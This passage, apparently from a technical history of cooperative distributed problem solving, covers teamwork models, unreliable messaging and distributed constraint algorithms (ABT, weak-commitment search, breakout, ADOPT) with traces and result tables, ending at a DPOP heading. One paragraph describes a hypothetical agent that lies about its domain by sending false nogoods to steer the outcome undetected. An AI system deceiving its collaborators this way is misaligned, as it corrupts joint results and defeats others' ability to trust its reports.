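The simulation could not run the cautious team in real time with more than six attack helicopters. All the agents shared one workstation, so this limit reflects the computer's capacity as well as the volume of messages.

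STEAM removed almost all the earlier failures in test runs, but Tambe didn't run a controlled comparison with a well-developed set of special rules. The evidence that STEAM's rules are general is stronger. The transport team reused all 283 without any new coordination rules. A simulated football team used only 110, because its players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed, for example by missing a pass, and so couldn't apply the rules about failure.

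### Four stages of cooperation

GRATE* and STEAM were mostly concerned with teams that already had a reason to exist. In *The cooperative problem-solving process* (1999), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings model the whole course of cooperation in four stages, starting with the mental states that lead an agent to ask for help:

1. Recognition: an agent has a goal and sees that a group could help it achieve that goal.
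2. Team formation: the agent asks others for help, and if this succeeds, they become jointly committed to the goal.
3. Plan formation: the group agrees on how to achieve it.
4. Team action: the members carry out the plan and follow rules about what to do if a commitment ends.

The model partly meets the 1985 criticism, because its process starts with one agent's goal and the others may refuse. Its stages also help in diagnosing failures. The pilot that flew off alone left before team formation was complete. In another of Tambe's cases, no one had the job of scouting, which was a failure of plan formation. The commander that went home without telling the others failed during team action. Agents can also return to an earlier stage, as STEAM's do when they go back to planning after losing a scout. The model doesn't specify how agents should bargain over a plan or share the gains, which self-interested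 agents would have to settle.

### Beliefs that agents can't fully have

All these theories require mutual belief, and messages can't create it if the channel may lose them. Suppose A tells B about the locked door. A doesn't know whether the message arrived, so B confirms it. B then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after two generals who must attack together and can communicate only by messengers who may never arrive.

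Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. If they can't, an agent may never fulfil its duty to inform the other. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q as an escape clause, for example by giving the agreement an expiry date. If both agents know the date and have reliable clocks, they don't need a message to learn that the agreement has ended, but B would still wait beside the table until that date.

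STEAM's leader repeats its request if it hears no reply. Suppose the channel loses one message in ten, independently each time. The chance that B receives nothing is 1 in 10 after one message and 1 in 100 after two. Tambe's rule can also be used to decide when to stop. If sending a message carries a penalty of 2 and leaving B uninformed a penalty of 100, a second copy is worthwhile because 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 2. A third isn't, because 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is less than 2. A small risk of failure remains, which is often acceptable for moving a table but may not be for a joint attack. Tambe left the general problem of unreliable channels for future work.

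A second objection is computational. In the logic of Levesque and colleagues, agents have consistent beliefs and perfect knowledge of their own beliefs and goals. They also believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no real program can manage. The logic is also too expressive for any program to decide in every case whether one statement follows from others.

Tambe replies that the theories are specifications for designers, and that agents aren't meant to prove theorems with them. GRATE* and STEAM support this, since both run on ordinary rules such as "if the joint action has become impossible, tell the other members". The drawback is that a proof about the logic no longer guarantees anything about the program. Jennings admits that the gap between the theory and the rules of GRATE* is quite large.

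Perfect communication and unlimited computing power would not make agents trust each other. Levesque and colleagues point out that if one party to a treaty suspects the other, or even believes the other suspects it, the parties have no joint commitment. Their definition specifies what each side must believe but not how to detect a false promise, so agents with conflicting goals still need a way to check on each other.

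## Distributed constraint satisfaction and asynchronous backtracking, 1988–1998

While theorists of teamwork worked on joint intentions, other researchers studied a narrower problem, in which agents only have to choose options that fit together. This let them prove results about the algorithm the agents run. One problem they had in mind was repairing broken communication circuits.

### Broken circuits

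Susan Conry and Robert Meyer worked on the US military's communication network in Europe, which had about 200 sites. Each human controller looked after one part of it. When a link failed, the controllers had to find new routes for the circuits that had used it. Conry and Meyer wanted to give each controller an assistant agent. Each agent would know only the links in its own region and those it shared with a neighbouring region.

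Meyer and Conry (1989), in *Northeast Artificial Intelligence Consortium Annual Report*, give an example with five regions, A to E. A circuit from E to A runs over links R28, R10, R7, R6 and R5 until R10, which lies inside B, fails. Agent E can reach B over R28, so it asks B to continue the route. B can no longer get through its own region and asks D, which asks C. C finds two ways on. One leads directly into A, and the other leads back into B, which can reach A from that side. The agents have now built two complete routes:

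- R28, R21, R19, R14, R11, R5;
- R28, R21, R19, R30, R7, R6, R5.

No agent has seen the whole of either route. B received two requests, one from E and one from C, and has to work out that both belong to the second route. If it treated them as alternatives, it might later reserve links for only half of a circuit. So each agent adds a tag to every request it passes on, and B recognizes its own tag when the route comes back.

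When several circuits break at once, finding routes is easier than choosing among them, because the routes compete for links. Meyer and Conry describe four agents with four circuits to restore and 18 possible plans between them. If agent D helps with circuit 1 in the way they label D-b, it has enough links left to help with only one of the other three circuits. D cannot tell from its own records whether this limit matters. A and C can restore circuit 1 without D, and all four circuits can then work.

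In their solution, agents tell each other what a choice would prevent. D works out which circuits it would have to give up if it chose D-b, and tells the agents whose parts of the route would join its own. C has one option for circuit 1 that depends on D and one that doesn't, so it now has a reason to prefer the second. C never needs to learn which links D has. Conry, Kuwabara and colleagues call this procedure multistage negotiation (*Multistage negotiation for distributed constraint satisfaction*, 1991). The procedure also lets an agent recognize when the agents can't restore every circuit, and they then look for a way to restore a smaller set.

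### Variables, domains and owners

*Distributed Constraint Satisfaction for Formalizing Distributed Problem Solving* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1992) proposed viewing CDPS itself as constraint satisfaction. Makoto Yokoo and Toru Ishida developed this general model with Edmund Durfee, who co-invented partial global planning, and Kazuhiro Kuwabara, who also worked on multistage negotiation. Sycara, Roth, Sadeh and Fox had presented a related model in 1991, in *Distributed Constrained Heuristic Search*. *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues, 1998) gives the full version of the 1992 model.

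A distributed CSP extends an ordinary CSP, in which each variable x1, x2, …, xn has a finite list of possible values, called its domain, and the rules are called constraints. It adds two relations. One assigns each variable to an agent, and the other specifies which agents know each constraint. The agents have solved the problem when every variable has a value and every constraint known to any agent is satisfied.

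Yokoo and Hirayama (2000), in *Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Satisfaction*, show how to express the broken-circuits problem as a distributed constraint satisfaction problem. Each agent has a variable for each circuit, whose values are the partial routes the agent could contribute. The constraints prevent any link from carrying more than its capacity. In Meyer and Conry's example, D would also need a value meaning "take no part". Otherwise the agents could not find the solution that leaves D out of circuit 1. Yokoo and Hirayama list other uses, including a hospital timetable for ten departments of 20 nurses each. Each department could mostly plan alone, but the departments had to share transport for the nurses.

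Owning a variable lets an agent propose values for it, while knowing a constraint only lets an agent accept or reject proposals. Silaghi and Yokoo (2007), in *Distributed Constraint Reasoning*, compare owners to a parliament, which alone may propose a referendum, and the other agents to citizens, who vote on it. In their example, three people organize a conference. Alice has a rule about its time and place, Bob has one about the place and the general chair, and Carol has one about the time and the chair. None of them naturally owns the time. To fit a common form of the model, Alice has to act as two agents, and Carol has to take on an extra variable whose value nobody wants to know.

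To simplify the description of their algorithms, Yokoo and colleagues assume that each agent has exactly one variable, each constraint covers two variables, and each agent knows every constraint on its own variable. Because each agent has only one variable, x1 can name both the agent and its variable.

They also make assumptions about messages, and the proofs depend on all of them. An agent can send a message to any agent whose address it knows. A message may take any length of time, but it always arrives, and messages from one agent to another arrive in the order they were sent.

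### Why not collect the data?

If one agent could gather every variable, domain and constraint, it could solve the problem alone with an ordinary algorithm. Yokoo and colleagues give three reasons for not doing so:

- Sending everything takes a lot of communication, which was also Durfee's objection to collecting raw sensor data in one place.
- Translating the data takes work. An agent may hold a constraint as a complicated piece of its own program, and to share it would have to write out a table of permitted combinations. Two variables with 50 values each already need a table with 2,500 entries.
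- Some agents have to keep their data private, for example when each one acts as secretary to a different person.

The communication argument can favor either a leader or distributed search. An agent sends its data to a leader once, while agents that search together may exchange messages for a very long time. Meyer and Conry's tests, on simulated networks of twelve sites in five regions, were mixed. A single agent that knew every detail was the slowest in every layout. In a second arrangement, each agent worked out its own partial routes and sent only those to one agent, which joined them up. This did better overall than their fully distributed method when the regions formed a line or a ring. When every region bordered every other, the distributed method became faster as the number of circuits grew, but it sent the most messages. Meyer and Conry still preferred it for a military network,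 because the second arrangement stops working if an enemy destroys one site.

Privacy and the danger of relying on one agent are therefore the more lasting reasons. The algorithm that Yokoo and colleagues designed protects privacy only partly, because agents reveal their choices and some consequences of their constraints.

### Taking turns

The simplest way to search without a leader is synchronous backtracking, in which the agents act in a fixed order. Agent x1 picks a value and passes it to x2, which adds a value that fits and passes both to x3, and so on. An agent that can't find a fitting value sends the partial solution back, and the agent before it tries another value. The search eventually covers every possibility, but only one agent works at a time. The agents also have to agree on the order beforehand, and each has to find out who comes immediately before and after it.

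In asynchronous backtracking (ABT), all the agents choose values at the same time and keep correcting them. ABT also needs a priority order, but alphabetical order is enough, with earlier names having higher priority. An agent only has to know the names of the agents it shares a constraint with. For each constraint, the higher-priority agent sends its value to the lower-priority agent, which must choose a value that satisfies the constraint.

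The four-region map, which got stuck with A red, D green and both B and C blue, shows the effect of the priority order. Under ABT, C considers A and B but ignores D, so it turns green. D then has one blue neighbour and one green one, so it turns red, and the map is legal.

Without a priority order, agents can keep reacting to each other's changes forever. Suppose two neighbours must have different colours, each can be red or green, and both start red. Each sees the conflict and turns green, which creates a new conflict, so both turn red again. Longer loops can also form, where a change by x1 makes x2 change, then x3, then x1 again. If only the lower-priority agent in each pair gives way, no such loop can form.

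### The algorithm

An agent uses two main kinds of message. It sends an "ok?" message to announce its value to a lower agent and ask whether that value is acceptable. It sends a nogood message to tell a higher agent that a particular combination of values is impossible. Each agent also keeps an agent view, its record of the values that higher agents have announced. Agent i runs the following program.

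```
AT THE START
    choose any value from my domain
    send ok?(i, my value) to each lower agent I have a link to

WHEN ok?(j, v) ARRIVES
    view[j] := v
    CHECK

WHEN nogood(j, N) ARRIVES
    keep N as a new constraint
    for each other agent k in N that I have no link to:
        ask k for a link
        view[k] := the value N gives for k
    old := my value
    CHECK
    if my value = old: send ok?(i, my value) to j

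WHEN k ASKS FOR A LINK
    add k to the lower agents I have links to
    send ok?(i, my value) to k

CHECK
    if my value breaks a constraint or a kept nogood, given my view:
        if another value in my domain breaks none:
            take it
            send ok?(i, my value) to each lower agent I have a link to
        else: BACKTRACK

BACKTRACK
    N := values in my view that together rule out my whole domain
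    if N is empty: tell every agent "no solution" and stop
    j := the lowest-priority agent in N
    send nogood(i, N) to j
    delete view[j]
    CHECK
```

Several steps handle messages that cross or arrive late. By the time a nogood reaches an agent, the agent may have changed its value. Every nogood therefore lists the values that caused the problem, and the recipient reacts only if they all match its own value and its current view. It keeps the nogood either way, since the combination is still impossible.

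An agent that sends a nogood deletes the recipient's value from its own view and proceeds as if the recipient will change that value. If the recipient keeps its value, the sender's view is missing a value that is still in force, so the recipient has to announce it again.

A nogood can also connect agents that had no constraint between them. If x3 tells x2 that x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 can't both hold, x2 has a new constraint that involves x1. It now needs to know when x1's value changes, so it asks x1 for a link. The link means only that x1 will keep x2 informed, and it requires no new physical connection.

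Yokoo and colleagues prefer each nogood to be as small as possible, because a smaller one rules out more combinations. But finding the smallest takes computation, so an agent may send its whole view as the nogood.

### A trace with three agents

Yokoo and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with three agents. The domains are {1, 2} for x1, {2} for x2, and {1, 2} for x3, and the constraints are x1 ≠ x3 and x2 ≠ x3. Since x2 has to be 2, x3 has to be 1 and x1 has to be 2, but no agent has all the information needed to work this out.

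Suppose that x1 starts with 1, x2 with 2 and x3 with 1, that every message takes one round to arrive, and that an agent reads all its messages before it acts.

| Round | Values after the round (x1, x2, x3) | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 1 | x1 to x3: ok? 1. x2 to x3: ok? 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | x3 to x2: nogood {x1 = 1, x2 = 2} |
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | x2 to x1: request for a link. x2 to x1: nogood {x1 = 1}. x2 to x3: ok? 2 |
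| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | x1 to x2: ok? 2. x1 to x3: ok? 2. x3 to x2: nogood {x1 = 1, x2 = 2} |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | x2 to x3: ok? 2 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 1 | none |

In round 2, x3 finds that x1 rules out 1 and x2 rules out 2. It sends a nogood to x2, the lower-priority agent of the two. It then deletes x2's value from its agent view and takes the value 2, which is consistent with x1.

In round 3, x2 records the nogood and requests a link from x1. Its only possible value is 2, so x1 = 1 is impossible whatever values the other agents take, and x2 reports this to x1. It then confirms its value to x3.

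In round 4, x1 changes to 2, but x3 hasn't received this update yet. It has just received another message that x2 is 2, so it runs out of values again and repeats its nogood.

In round 5, x2 receives that repeated nogood together with x1's new value. The nogood applies only when x1 is 1, so x2 keeps its value and confirms it again. Meanwhile, x3 receives x1's new value of 2 and changes its own to 1. In round 6, x3 receives x2's confirmation, which is consistent with its new value, and no agent has more messages to send. The agents have reached (2, 2, 1) after ten messages.

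The trace also shows how much the algorithm depends on reliable delivery. If x1's message to x3 in round 4 were lost, x3 would still believe that x1 is 1 and would reply with the same nogood whenever x2 confirmed its value. x2 would know that the nogood no longer applied and would confirm its value again. The two agents would repeat these messages forever, although each followed the program exactly.

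The agents have also learned rather little about one another. x1 knows that it can't have the value 1, but not which constraint forbids it. An agent can gradually collect the values in another agent's domain from its announcements, but can't know whether the list is complete, because the other agent may have values it never tried. A leader would learn much more. Secrecy still isn't guaranteed, and Silaghi and Yokoo point out that a solution can itself reveal a secret. Agents that need a guarantee have to use cryptographic methods, which take more work.

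### Why the agents stop, and why they are right

An algorithm is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it finds a solution when one exists and reports failure when none exists. ABT is both sound and complete, given the assumptions about messages.

Asynchronous backtracking is sound because all constraints are satisfied whenever every agent is waiting and no message is in transit, a state that Silaghi and Yokoo call quiescence. A lower-priority agent checks each constraint. If the constraint were violated, that agent would be changing its value or sending a nogood instead of waiting.

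A report of failure is also correct, because each nogood follows logically from the constraints, and a nogood that contains no values means that no combination of values satisfies them.

Yokoo and colleagues prove by induction on the priority order that the agents cannot run forever. The highest-priority agent, x1, receives only nogoods. Because its domain is finite, x1 must eventually either keep a value that no nogood rules out or find all its values ruled out and report that there is no solution.

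Suppose that every agent above xk has settled on a value but xk keeps changing. Once the settled values have reached every agent, the nogoods that xk receives contain only those values and xk's own, so they apply. Each one removes a value from xk's finite domain. Eventually xk either finds a value that no nogood rules out and stops changing, or runs out of values and sends a nogood to an agent above it, which would then have to change its settled value. Both cases contradict the assumption, so xk must settle too. Repeating the argument from x2 downwards shows that all the agents settle.

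However, the agents cannot detect that they have finished. At the end of round 5, x3 has the right value but can't tell whether another message is coming. ABT has no step for detecting quiescence, so a system that uses it needs a separate procedure, such as Chandy and Lamport's method of taking a snapshot of a whole network. Failure needs no such procedure, because the agent that finds the empty nogood announces it.

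The guarantee doesn't cover speed. Constraint satisfaction is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and ABT's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sixty agents with three colours each have 3⁶⁰ possible combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Memory is much less of a problem. An agent can discard nogoods once it has used them to make a new one, along with any that don't match its current view, so it never needs more than one for each value in its domain.

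The long searches usually come from a bad choice by an agent near the top of the order. Yokoo and colleagues show this with four queens on a 4 × 4 chessboard, where each agent places the queen in one row and no queen may attack another. x1 starts with its queen in a corner, and no solution has a queen there. x1 moves only after x2 has tried both squares open to it, and x2 gives up a square only after x3 and x4 have shown that it can't work. On a large board, the lower agents might take far too long to prove that such a choice is wrong.

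### What the experiments measured

Yokoo and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulator that counted cycles. In each cycle, an agent reads its messages, computes and sends replies, which arrive in the next cycle. They compared ABT with synchronous backtracking on the queens puzzle, averaging 100 runs for each board size. To make the comparison fair, they let the synchronous version jump back directly to the agent that had caused a failure, as ABT does.

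ABT's advantage over taking turns grew with the size of the board, and with more than 18 queens it was about twice as fast. A queen attacks at most three squares in any other row, which can rule out three quarters of another agent's choices on a 4 × 4 board but at most a sixth on an 18 × 18 board. Agents that choose at the same time mostly choose well when their choices seldom conflict. If conflicts are common, a low-priority agent's early work is usually useless because it has to wait for the higher-priority agents to settle, and ABT becomes almost as slow as taking turns.

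The 1992 paper had already reported that distribution is worthwhile when the agents' problems are loosely coupled, and the 1998 results agree. But both algorithms in the queens experiment were distributed, so it shows only that working at the same time can be better than taking turns. It didn't test whether several agents do better than a single solver with all the data. The twofold gain also leaves out communication. ABT sends more messages per cycle, and Yokoo and colleagues concede that the synchronous version might be just as efficient once messages are counted. They also didn't count the work of setting the order in the synchronous version or of detecting when ABT has finished.

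ABT performed poorly on larger problems. Yokoo and Hirayama tested it on solvable problems of colouring networks with three colours. They ran ten problems of each size from ten different starting points, with a limit of 1,000 cycles per run. ABT solved 13 percent of the runs with 60 agents and 120 links, and none with 90 or 120 agents. The average for 60 agents was 917 cycles, with each unfinished run counted as 1,000, so the successful runs averaged about 365.

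Each agent in these networks had only four links on average, so a problem can be hard for ABT even when it has few links. An agent with three colours and four neighbours can easily run out of choices, whereas a queen on a large board shares constraints with every other queen and still has plenty of squares left.

Yokoo and colleagues also tried a realistic version of the circuit problem, using data from a network run by the Japanese telephone company NTT. Ten agents each had to choose one of 50 candidate routes so that no two used the same circuit. The researchers improved ABT by having each agent prefer, among the values it could take, the one that conflicted with the fewest lower agents. In 63 of 100 runs, the agents found a solution after an average of 93 cycles. In the other 37, they had found none after 1,000 cycles.

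A split like this would be unlikely if the problems were all moderately hard. Yokoo and colleagues attribute it to the starting values of the high-priority agents. If those values were good, the other agents quickly found values that fit, but if one was bad, the agents below had to search exhaustively before it changed. They compare the fixed order to a rigid hierarchy in which nobody can easily correct a mistake at the top. Their remedy was weak-commitment search, in which an agent that gets stuck moves to the top of the order.

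### What the model covers

A distributed CSP precisely describes one central difficulty of CDPS, which is how agents that each know only part of a problem can make compatible choices. ABT resembles functionally accurate cooperation in that its agents act on tentative values and revise them. The aircraft trackers used evidence to correct their errors and could still end up with a wrong map, whereas ABT's agents continue until they have satisfied every constraint or ruled out every possibility. ABT can guarantee this because its model leaves out several things that made the earlier systems difficult to build.

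Asynchronous backtracking (ABT) does not cover decomposition. Somebody has to decide what the variables are, who owns them and which values they can take before it starts. In Meyer and Conry's network, finding the possible routes took a separate round of cooperation, and in the NTT experiment the researchers assumed that the candidate routes had been worked out beforehand. In the case of the duplicated contracts for the lorry on the border, ABT could make the two area contractors agree about a vehicle if a constraint required it, but neither contractor knew that both were tracking the same one. According to *Practical Negotiation Strategies*, constraint-based search and contracting both fix in advance which tasks and resources the agents negotiate about, while the challenge in CDPS is generally to identify the right knowledge to exchange.

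The basic model also cannot represent uncertain data. A constraint is either satisfied or violated, and values have no credibility ratings. Yokoo and Hirayama point out that if a noisy sensor leads some agents to a wrong interpretation, there may be no solution. ABT then correctly reports that the problem is impossible, which does not help someone who needs the best available map. Multistage negotiation could fall back on a smaller set of circuits. Later versions of the model allow a similar fallback by letting agents violate some constraints.

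The proofs also assume that agents are honest. On the four-region map, D must always end up the same colour as A. If D would rather not be red, it can pretend that red isn't in its domain and send a nogood for each of the two ways to colour B and C while A is red. These would propagate up the order until A changed colour. Nobody could detect the lie, because only D knows its domain. Silaghi and Yokoo remark that self-interested agents can't realistically be expected to follow an algorithm strictly.

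Finally, the problem has to stay the same while the agents solve it. If another link fails, this adds a constraint, and the agents can carry on from where they are because their nogoods are still correct. But if someone repairs a link, some nogoods may forbid combinations that have become possible. In the basic algorithm, a nogood lists the values that clash but not the constraints that made them clash, so an agent can't tell which nogoods to discard. Yokoo and Hirayama listed changing problems and deadlines among the questions still open in 2000. Mailler, Lesser and Horling later designed a negotiation protocol for allocating resources in constantly changing conditions. Agents using it look for a good allocation in the time available and relax constraints where they have to.

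## Faster and more general constraint algorithms, 1994–2026

Asynchronous backtracking can take a very long time to undo a bad choice near the top of its fixed priority order of agents. If 30 lower-ranked agents each have two colours left, they may have to rule out as many as 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion, before the agent at the top changes colour.

Makoto Yokoo had worked on the same problem for the case where a single program solves a constraint problem. His weak-commitment search (1994) builds a partial solution one variable at a time. When no value fits the next variable, the program drops the whole partial solution and starts again, using the current values as a first guess. It records the dropped combination as a nogood so that it never builds it again. In Yokoo's tests, weak-commitment search was 3 to 10 times more efficient than backtracking that chose values the same way.

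In a network, no agent holds the partial solution, so none can drop it, and several agents might try to restart at once. Yokoo (1995), in *Asynchronous Weak-commitment Search for Solving Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, got the same effect as dropping the partial solution and restarting by letting the agents' priorities change.

### Moving a stuck agent to the top

Each agent has a priority value, which starts at 0 and which it sends along with its choice. A larger number ranks higher, and alphabetical order settles ties. Agents mostly behave as in asynchronous backtracking, except in two respects. If several values fit with the higher-ranked agents, an agent takes the one that breaks the fewest constraints with lower-ranked agents. If no value fits, it does the following:

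1. It sends a nogood to every agent named in that nogood.
2. It sets its priority value to one more than the highest it knows of.
3. It takes the value that breaks the fewest constraints, and announces it.

If the agent has already sent the same nogood, it does none of this and waits for the next message.

Yokoo illustrates the rule with the four-queens puzzle, again starting x1's queen in the corner, where it can't stay. The first three queens are on squares 1, 4 and 2 of their rows, which leaves x4 no safe square. It raises its priority to 1 and moves to square 3, where only x3 attacks it. x3 now ranks below x4 and must move, but it has no safe square either, so it raises its priority to 2 and moves to square 1. x1 is in the same column and now ranks below x3, so it moves to square 2, which solves the puzzle.

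The guarantee of finding a solution depends on agents remembering nogoods. Suppose A, B and C must all have different colours and only red and green are available. Whenever two of them differ, the third has no colour left, so it moves to the top of the priority order and takes a colour that clashes with one of the others. If the agents forgot their nogoods, they could overtake one another forever. But two of the three agents can differ in only six ways. Agents that remember these as nogoods can work out that A can't be red, because B could then be neither red nor green, and that A can't be green for the same reason. They then report that there is no solution.

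The general proof uses the same argument. Priorities change only when an agent finds a new nogood, and the number of possible nogoods is finite, so the priorities eventually stop changing. From then on, the agents run asynchronous backtracking, which is complete.

That finite number can be enormous. With 60 agents and three colours, a nogood can leave out each agent or give it one of three colours, which makes 4⁶⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁶. The memory each agent needs can therefore grow exponentially, unlike in asynchronous backtracking. Yokoo found that agents keeping only their ten latest nogoods still solved all the test problems, although they lost the guarantee.

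Yokoo compared three algorithms on 100 runs of each problem, stopping any run that reached 1,000 cycles and counting it as 1,000. The middle column shows results for asynchronous backtracking with the better way of choosing values but a fixed order of agents.

| Problem | Asynchronous backtracking | With fewest-conflicts choice | Weak-commitment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 queens | 100%, 105 cycles | 100%, 103 | 100%, 42 |
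| 100 queens | 14%, 931 | 30%, 851 | 100%, 51 |
| 1,000 queens | 0% | 16%, 892 | 100%, 30 |
| Colouring, 60 agents | 13%, 917 | 12%, 938 | 100%, 59 |
| Colouring, 120 agents | 0% | 0% | 100%, 106 |
| NTT circuits | 32%, 985 | 63%, 428 | 100%, 17 |

Choosing values more carefully helped much less than changing the order. The last two columns involve the same amount of computation per cycle, so comparing them is fair in that respect, but Yokoo did not count messages. A stuck agent in weak-commitment search sends messages to every agent in its nogood, while a stuck agent in asynchronous backtracking sends a message to only one.

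### Does flexible authority beat a hierarchy?

Yokoo treats the priority order as a hierarchy of authority and concludes that a flexible organization, which can gradually discard bad decisions, performs better than a rigid one.

Yokoo's experiments are good evidence only against an arbitrary hierarchy that can't correct itself. The fixed order was alphabetical, so the agents at the top had no better information or judgment than the others, and they started with random values. When they happened to start with good values, as in the successful NTT runs, the fixed order did well. People usually hold authority for some reason, but no agent in the tests corresponded to a manager who knows more than the staff.

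Reorganizing also took unusually little work. Corkill and Lesser had wanted tracking networks to redesign their own structure, which meant weighing the disruption of moving responsibility for whole areas. In weak-commitment search, an agent changes the structure by adding a number to a message, and it needs no particular skill to take charge. Whichever agent is stuck gains authority, which makes sense when the agents are interchangeable but less sense when one of them is bad at its job.

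### Distributed breakout

Distributed breakout, which Yokoo and Hirayama describe alongside the other two algorithms, has no priority order. Neighbouring agents compare how much each could improve the current assignment before either changes its value, so that they don't react to each other's changes forever.

Every constraint has a weight, which starts at 1. The agents alternate between two steps. In the first, each agent tells its neighbours its current value. In the second, each agent works out how far it could reduce the total weight of its broken constraints by changing its value, and sends that number to its neighbours. An agent may change its value only if no neighbour has a larger number, and ties go to the agent whose name comes first. Agents that are not neighbours can change at the same time.

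Sometimes no agent can improve anything even though some constraints are still broken. An agent can't see the whole network, so it checks a weaker condition, that it is breaking a constraint and neither it nor any neighbour can improve. If so, it adds 1 to the weight of each constraint it is breaking. This makes the current position look worse until a change becomes worthwhile.

In Yokoo and Hirayama's example, six agents stand in a ring, with an extra link between x2 and x5, and each can be black or white. Three links, x1–x6, x3–x4 and x2–x5, are broken because they join agents of the same colour. x1 could repair its link to x6 by turning black, but it would then clash with x2, so it gains nothing. The others are stuck in similar ways. After the weight of each broken link rises to 2, x1 gains 1 by changing, because it repairs a link of weight 2 and breaks one of weight 1. So do x3, x4 and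 x6. x1 and x3 turn black because their names come before those of x6 and x4, the neighbours they tie with. Three links are still broken, with a total weight of 4, but all of them now involve x2, which repairs them by turning white.

The weights move the agents out of a bad position but don't record which combinations are impossible. If three agents must all have different colours and only two colours are available, they raise weights and swap colours forever. Breakout therefore can't prove that a problem has no solution, and it isn't guaranteed to find one that exists.

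### Which algorithm for which problem

Yokoo and Hirayama compared breakout with weak-commitment search on solvable problems with three colours. In the first three rows of the table, the network has twice as many links as agents. In the last three, it has 2.7 times as many, close to the point at which about half of all random problems have a solution. Problems there are especially difficult because with fewer links there are usually many solutions, and with more, contradictions tend to show up early.

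| Agents | Links | Weak-commitment search | Distributed breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 180 | 100%, 70 cycles | 100%, 151 |
| 120 | 240 | 100%, 106 | 100%, 210 |
| 150 | 300 | 100%, 159 | 100%, 279 |
| 90 | 243 | 97%, 1,870 | 100%, 517 |
| 120 | 324 | 65%, 6,428 | 100%, 866 |
| 150 | 405 | 29%, 8,250 | 100%, 1,176 |

Asynchronous backtracking failed on the easier problems of this size. On those problems, weak-commitment search took roughly half as many cycles as breakout, partly because its agents can change their values in every cycle, while breakout agents can do so only in every second cycle. On the hard problems, breakout was much faster and solved all of them. Yokoo and Hirayama suggest that agents should change their values more cautiously when a problem is critically difficult.

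This also complicates Yokoo's lesson about authority, since the method that did best on the hardest problems gives no agent lasting authority over another. But all these problems had solutions. If a problem has no solution, only the two complete algorithms can prove that, and on a large problem they may take too long to be useful.

### When the agents can't satisfy every rule

When no solution exists but agents still have to act, they need to relax the problem. Yokoo and Hirayama describe two ways to do this. In one, agents minimize the largest number of constraints violated for any single agent. In the other, people rank the constraints by importance, and the agents drop the least important ones until the rest can be satisfied.

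A distributed constraint optimization problem (DCOP) is more general. Modi, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, define it as a distributed CSP in which each constraint is a cost function. For two agents i and j with values dᵢ and dⱼ, the function fᵢⱼ(dᵢ, dⱼ) gives a cost of zero or more, or infinity for a combination that is forbidden outright. The agents look for the values that minimize

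F = the sum of fᵢⱼ(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all constraints.

Some researchers maximize total benefit instead of minimizing total cost, which is equivalent. An ordinary distributed CSP is the case in which every constraint has zero cost when satisfied and a positive cost when violated.

Consider A, B and C again, with two colours and a penalty for each pair that shares a colour: 5 for A and B, 3 for B and C, and 1 for A and C.

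| Who shares a colour | Cost |
|---|---|
| All three | 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 |
| A and B | 5 |
| B and C | 3 |
| A and C | 1 |

The best answer gives A and C the same colour and B the other, at a cost of 1. No agent knows all three costs, but the agents must both find this arrangement and establish that no other has a lower cost.

### Searching with bounds: ADOPT

Modi and colleagues' ADOPT algorithm arranges the agents in a tree. Constraints may link an agent only to those above or below it on the same branch, so different branches can work independently. Each agent announces its value to the neighbours below it and reports costs to the agent directly above. Each report contains a lower bound on the cost, an upper bound that the agents can achieve, and the values of the higher agents on which the bounds depend.

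In the example, put A at the top, B below A and C below B, and let all three start with red.

1. B hears that A is red. Staying red would cost 5, so B turns green.
2. C hears that A is red and B is green. Its cheapest choice is red, which costs 1, and it reports this to B.
3. B has no cost of its own to add. It tells A that if A is red, the best possible total is exactly 1.
4. A knows that red costs 1 and only that green costs at least 0. It turns green.
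5. B turns red, C turns green, and B reports that green also costs exactly 1.
6. A's lower and upper bounds are now both 1, so it stops and tells B to stop, and B tells C.

In step 4, A abandons red without proof that green is better. In earlier complete methods, agents changed a value only after proving that it couldn't lead to the best solution, which required gathering costs from the whole network. ADOPT's agents always try the value with the smallest lower bound, so they can act on whatever reports have arrived.

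Agents may therefore abandon a good arrangement and have to rebuild it later. Remembering every arrangement would take too much memory, so an agent remembers only a lower bound on the cost. It passes this bound down as a threshold, and the agents below it need not look for an arrangement with a lower cost than that. An agent with several branches below it has to split the threshold without knowing the right shares. In an example from Modi and colleagues, an agent has a threshold of 11 and its own cost is 1, so it allots 5 to each of two branches. When one branch reports a cost of at least 6, the agent raises that branch's share to 6 and lowers the other's to 4.

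The agents can also use the bounds to detect when they have finished, which in asynchronous backtracking takes a separate procedure. The bounds also let them stop early with a solution that is within a chosen distance of the best. If users of the three-agent example will accept a total up to 1 above the best, A can stop after step 3, because it has an arrangement with a total of 1 and no total can be below 0.

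Modi and colleagues tested ADOPT on three-colouring problems in which the agents try to break as few constraints as possible. With 14 agents and twice as many links as agents, it took about a hundredth as many cycles as the standard synchronous method. To find out why, they built a second synchronous algorithm that searches much as ADOPT does but lets only one agent act at a time. ADOPT was 8 times faster than this second algorithm with 40 agents and twice as many links, but only 2 to 2.4 times faster when there were three times as many links as agents. As in the earlier queens experiments, working at the same time helped more when the agents depended less on one another.

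Accepting an approximate answer saved much more time. With 18 agents and 54 links, allowing up to 5 extra broken constraints cut the number of cycles 35-fold, to under 200. Allowing up to 3 extra still gave the best answer in 90 percent of cases, and in the rest the answer broke only one more constraint than the best. The worst-case time remains exponential in the number of agents. *BnB-ADOPT* (Yeoh, Felner and Koenig, 2010) kept ADOPT's message system but replaced its search with branch and bound.

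### Few messages, large tables: DPOP

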